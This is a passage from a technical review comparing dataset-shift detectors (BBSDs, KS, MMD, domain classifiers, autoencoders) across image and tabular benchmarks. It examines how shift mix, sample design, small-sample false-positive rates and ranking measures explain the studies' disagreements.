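| Ginsberg and colleagues | CIFAR-10.1, tissue, heart disease | Outputs, embeddings, ensembles, Detectron | Natural | 10–50 | 100 | Detection rate | Detectron's threshold set on source samples |
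| Hinder and colleagues | Artificial streams | Features; KS, MMD, domain classifier | Position, correlation, rotation | 150 and 250 per window | 500 | AUROC | Only through AUROC |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Artificial | Features; KS, MMD, domain classifier | Mean of one feature | 500 | 200 | Detection rate | Near 5% for their own test |

Only the three MNIST and CIFAR-10 studies share their data and shifts. For the others, looking for causes of disagreement within each study is more useful than comparing the published rates directly.

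### The mix of shifts

The headline figure of the 2019 study is the plain mean of ten shift types, and each type counts equally however common it is in practice. The detection rates for the separate shifts allow other weightings. These are the averages at n = 1,000 for the two leading combinations:

| Shifts included | BBSDs + KS | Untrained autoencoder + MMD |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.70 | 0.61 |
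| Gaussian noise (three) | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Image transformations (three) | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| All except noise (seven) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| All except adversarial (nine) | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The order reverses on noise alone, with the autoencoder ahead, although the difference is only about one standard error. The autoencoder could therefore have ranked first in a benchmark of sensor faults. But noise would need about 72% of the weight, instead of its actual 30%, for the two combinations to tie.

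Adversarial changes account for nearly half of BBSDs' lead over the autoencoder. BBSDs detects 83% of them and the autoencoder 40%. Without that shift type, the lead shrinks from 0.09 to 0.05, which is between one and two standard errors, so this study gives users who don't expect attacks little reason to prefer either method.

The fraction of images shifted and the intensity of the shift affect this ranking less. With 1,000 images, BBSDs leads by 0.10 when 10% of them change, by 0.12 when half do and by 0.06 when all do. It also leads on small, medium and large shifts. With ten images, the autoencoder leads at all three fractions, by at most 0.05.

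The choice of shifts probably doesn't explain the reversal, although four of the ten that Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt tested were selection bias, which the image study left out. On tables, KS on raw features beats BBSDs on every shift type except the two that change class proportions, and those two would need about three quarters of the weight to bring BBSDs level.

For the shift families that both studies share, the tabular results can be reweighted to match the image study's mix. That mix has three noise shifts and roughly one each of adversarial changes, knock-outs and single-class targets (the single-class targets also contain an image change). With these weights, KS on raw features still leads the other method on the tabular data at n = 1,000, by 0.70 to 0.62. Without noise, the two are level at 0.42 and 0.43. The remaining reversal therefore comes from noise, which KS on raw features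 detects almost every time in tabular data. The different mix of shifts explains part of the disagreement between the studies, and the nature of tabular columns explains much of the rest.

### Unequal access to data

In the 2019 study, PCA, the trained autoencoder and the label classifier learned from 50,000 MNIST images or 40,000 CIFAR-10 images before any target images arrived. The label classifier also had the correct labels. The domain classifier had to learn from half of the samples under test, which means five target images at n = 10.

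The split costs the domain classifier twice. It learns from fewer images, and it has fewer left to test. The second cost is easy to calculate for any test that compares mean scores, such as the witness test of Kübler and colleagues. If the scores have variance v in both samples, the standard error of the difference in means is

√(v/n_source + v/n_target)

Suppose three tests use equally good scores and each has 100 target images. The power formula for the witness test then gives these detection rates for one and the same shift:

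| Design | Source images tested | Target images tested | Standard error | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each sample spent on training | 50 | 50 | 0.20√v | 50% |
| Fixed representation, equal samples | 100 | 100 | 0.14√v | 75% |
| Fixed representation, large source sample | 10,000 | 100 | 0.10√v | 95% |

The first row describes the situation of the learned tests in the 2022 benchmark, and the last row probably describes that of BBSDs in 2019. The design alone can therefore raise the detection rate from 50% to 95%.

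A manufacturer who already owns a trained classifier and a large source sample can use both, so the advantage of BBSDs is real in deployment, but it isn't evidence that softmax outputs are a better representation. More source images do not help every representation, since the trained autoencoder detected no more shifts than the untrained one.

Papers also count n differently. In the image benchmark, n includes the target images used to train a domain classifier. Koch and colleagues count only the images they test, so a rate at "n = 100" for their domain classifier can involve 600 target images. This difference makes their study and the 2019 study appear to disagree about domain classifiers more than they do.

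### What a representation ignores

More data solves a shortage of data, but it can't recover information that the representation has thrown away. The 2019 detection rates show the difference between the two problems. For BBSDs, they develop as follows:

| Shift | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Knock-out | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

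Using twenty times as many images does not change the detection rate for small noise, because the outputs contain almost no trace of it. The knock-out changes the outputs slightly, so a larger sample makes it easier to detect.

Whether BBSDs wins a comparison depends heavily on how many of the injected shifts fall into the first group. Small noise is the one clear case in the 2019 study. Wijaya and colleagues altered the sizes and positions of shapes for a classifier that had learned to ignore both. Roschewitz and colleagues changed the share of women for a pneumonia classifier. BBSDs did poorly on both shifts. Neither result contradicts the 2019 study, which did not inject shifts of this kind.

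The studies also use the name BBSDs for representations that are sensitive to different changes in the data. A little noise barely changes the output of a ResNet-18 trained on photographs, but a random forest's probabilities change whenever a value crosses one of its split points, so BBSDs can detect weak noise in tabular data.

### False alarms in small samples

Most of the studies compare methods at a nominal level of α = 0.05, but a KS test on ten examples can't operate at that level because, as Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt point out, the p-value of a small sample can take only a few values. With ten source and ten target examples, the gap between the cumulative distributions changes in steps of 0.1. The exact p-value is 0.052 at a gap of 0.6 and 0.012 at 0.7, so a single test rejects only at gaps of 0.7 or more and has a false-positive rate of 1.2%.

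The Bonferroni correction makes these jumps uneven across representations:

| Dimensions | Example | Smallest gap that rejects | Highest possible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single feature | 0.7 | 1.2% |
| 10 | Softmax outputs, ten classes | 0.8 | 2.1% |
| 32 | PCA, projection, autoencoder | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| 784 | MNIST pixels | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 3,072 | CIFAR-10 pixels | 1.0 | 3.3% |

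These figures assume continuous values and equal samples. Tests on ten softmax outputs may raise up to three times as many false alarms as tests on 32 principal components, purely because of rounding. The softmax tests also reject at a smaller gap, so rounding could explain part of their lead at n = 10. A large source sample makes the steps much finer, so rounding probably had little effect on the 2019 results. The tabular study did not have this benefit because both of its samples were the same size.

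Estimating cut-offs from unshifted data reduces the problem but does not remove it. A cut-off just above 0.052 would let the single test reject at a gap of 0.6, but its false-positive rate would jump from 1.2% to 5.2%, and no cut-off gives a rate in between. In larger samples, the conservative Bonferroni correction becomes the main distortion, as the calibrated cut-off of 0.089 for BBSDs on tables showed. Rejecting too often is a worse error than rejecting too rarely. Identifier columns made KS reject in every unshifted bucket of the retailer's table, and this false-positive rate of 100% makes its detection rate there meaningless.

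### The choice of measure

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt rank detectors by the smallest sample at which each one finds a shift. Their score falls by one point from n = 10 to n = 100 and again from n = 1,000 to n = 2,000, so a tenfold reduction in data counts as much as a twofold reduction. They then convert the scores to ranks on each dataset, which discards the size of the differences between detectors.

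KS on principal components and BBSDs come out almost equal under this system, with average ranks of 3.58 and 3.54. The accuracies at separate sample sizes show two quite different detectors:

| Detector | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, PCA | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| BBSDs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

PCA is slightly better with 100 rows and BBSDs is better with 2,000. The average rank doesn't show this reversal, which would matter to a user who knows how many rows arrive each day.

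Ranking the same detectors by AUROC instead of detection rate can reverse their order. With ten ImageNet images and ResNet50, the coverage detector had the highest AUROC but the lowest detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate. Mean p-values are even harder to compare with detection rates, because one large p-value can outweigh several clear detections.

### Drift strength and irrelevant dimensions

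Artificial data makes it possible to isolate why KS beats MMD in one comparison and loses in another, which the studies above cannot do because real images change in many ways at once. Hinder and colleagues generated streams of 750 examples with an abrupt change at a random point. In one dataset, a uniform square moves along its diagonal. In another, the correlation between two normally distributed features changes sign. In the third, a pair of overlapping squares rotates by 90 degrees. Only two features drift, and by default three more contain only noise.

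Every detector improved as the drift became stronger, but their ranking depended on what had changed. KS tests on separate features stayed close to chance when the correlation flipped or the squares rotated, because neither change alters the distribution of any single feature. MMD and the other kernel methods did not have this weakness.

How well a domain classifier detected shift depended on the model inside it. A random forest splits on one feature at a time, and it struggled with the same two changes as KS. Logistic regression did better than the forest on simple datasets and worse on complex ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier was the best of the four models on the flipped correlation and the worst on the moving square. This variation between models is consistent with the very different results for domain classifiers in 2019, 2022 and 2024.

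#### Noise features

All the detectors lost much of their power when Hinder and colleagues added features that do not drift. The drift became harder to detect with MMD and the domain classifier. With KS, unshifted samples began to look shifted, because the largest difference that arises by chance grows with the number of features.

The loss was so heavy because the default shift is small relative to chance variation. A movement of 0.125 along the diagonal shifts each of the two features by about 0.09 and produces a true gap of the same size. With 125 examples on each side, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.10 in a single unshifted feature, so any added noise feature can easily show a larger gap than the features that moved.

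The feature-wise tests used in this field apply the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the false-positive rate below α. Hinder and colleagues therefore go too far in advising against these tests in high dimensions when false alarms are a serious problem. The correction does reduce power, and whether MMD loses less power depends on the shift.

Maia Polo and colleagues first shifted the mean of a single normally distributed feature and compared KS, MMD, a domain classifier test and their own method, DetectShift. With 500 examples, the four methods had similar power curves, so the choice of test hardly matters when the data have one dimension and the shift is a simple change in mean.

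They then fixed the shift at 0.24 standard deviations and added up to 399 noise features. The domain classifier and DetectShift lost power slowly. A third method, which cuts the data into bins and compares the counts, did as badly with four features as the other two did with 400, because each added feature multiplies the number of bins. DetectShift, which averages the logarithm of a classifier's estimated odds instead of counting correct guesses, beat the domain classifier throughout. This is another case in which a continuous score does better than a binary one.

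This experiment did not include KS or MMD, but their likely results can largely be estimated. A shift of 0.24 produces a true KS gap of 0.096. With 500 examples in each sample, the detection threshold is 0.086 for one feature and 0.139 for 400, so KS would probably detect the shift with one feature but probably miss it with 400. MMD with a wide kernel roughly compares the mean vectors of the two samples. The shift adds 0.058 to the squared distance between them, but with 400 features that squared distance varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.113, so MMD would probably miss the shift too.

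If ten of the 400 features, rather than only one, each shift by 0.24, the signal for MMD grows tenfold, to about five standard deviations, and detection becomes almost certain. KS improves less, because the added features only give it more opportunities to cross the same threshold. KS is best suited to a large change in a few dimensions, and MMD to small changes in many dimensions or to a change in correlation. This difference accounts for much of the disagreement between the studies. Softmax outputs tend to show the first kind of change, and text embeddings and autoencoder codes the second.

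#### Outlier scores and split points

Hinder and colleagues also tested an alternative that Rabanser and colleagues suggested in 2019 but did not try. They scored examples with outlier detectors and density estimates and looked for a change in the scores. These methods performed so poorly that they had to raise the experiment's default strength to 0.5, four times the usual value. However, the drift in this experiment affected every example after the change. Rabanser and colleagues had in mind targets in which only 10% of the examples are anomalous, and the results do not show whether their suggestion works in that case.

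In another experiment, detectors did clearly better when the data was split exactly at the moment of change than when it was split at random. The image and tabular benchmarks always give the detector a perfect split, since the source sample contains no shifted examples and the target sample begins after the shift. If half of a target window dates from before the change, the difference between the two samples halves, and the test needs about four times as many examples to detect it. Published sample sizes are therefore too low for a monitor that runs on a stream.

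### Which orderings hold up

Continuous scores beat hard decisions in nearly every comparison. In the 2019 study, BBSDs, which uses continuous scores, detected more shifts than BBSDh, which uses hard labels, at all eight sample sizes. On tabular data, BBSDs had the better average rank on nine of the ten shift types and tied on joint subsampling. Learned tests also did better when they kept their continuous scores. The exception is the 3dshapes dataset with 32 classes, where hard labels did better on some shifts.

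The classifier's outputs are also a consistently good choice for detecting changes in class proportions. They did best on tabular data and on changes in prevalence in medical images. In the reproduction on MNIST and CIFAR-10, MMD on raw pixels detected about as many knock-outs as the outputs did, but no other representation has clearly beaten the outputs on this shift.

The ranking reverses just as reliably for changes that the classifier has learned to ignore. Tests on pixels detect weak noise, tests on concept labels detect a new mix of sizes, and tests on self-supervised features detect a new mix of patients. Tests on the classifier's outputs either miss these changes or need far larger samples to detect them.

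BBSDs does not keep its overall first place across the studies, because that ranking depends on the mix of shifts, a large source sample and a classifier with suitable invariances. The domain classifier's rank is no more stable, because it changes with the model and the amount of training data. MMD worked best with the untrained autoencoder on small images, but an encoder with random weights ranked last on mammograms.

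Neither KS nor MMD is better in general, either. On softmax outputs, KS clearly outperformed MMD with 1,000 images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also on ImageNet, though part of the ImageNet margin may come from the larger source sample used for KS.
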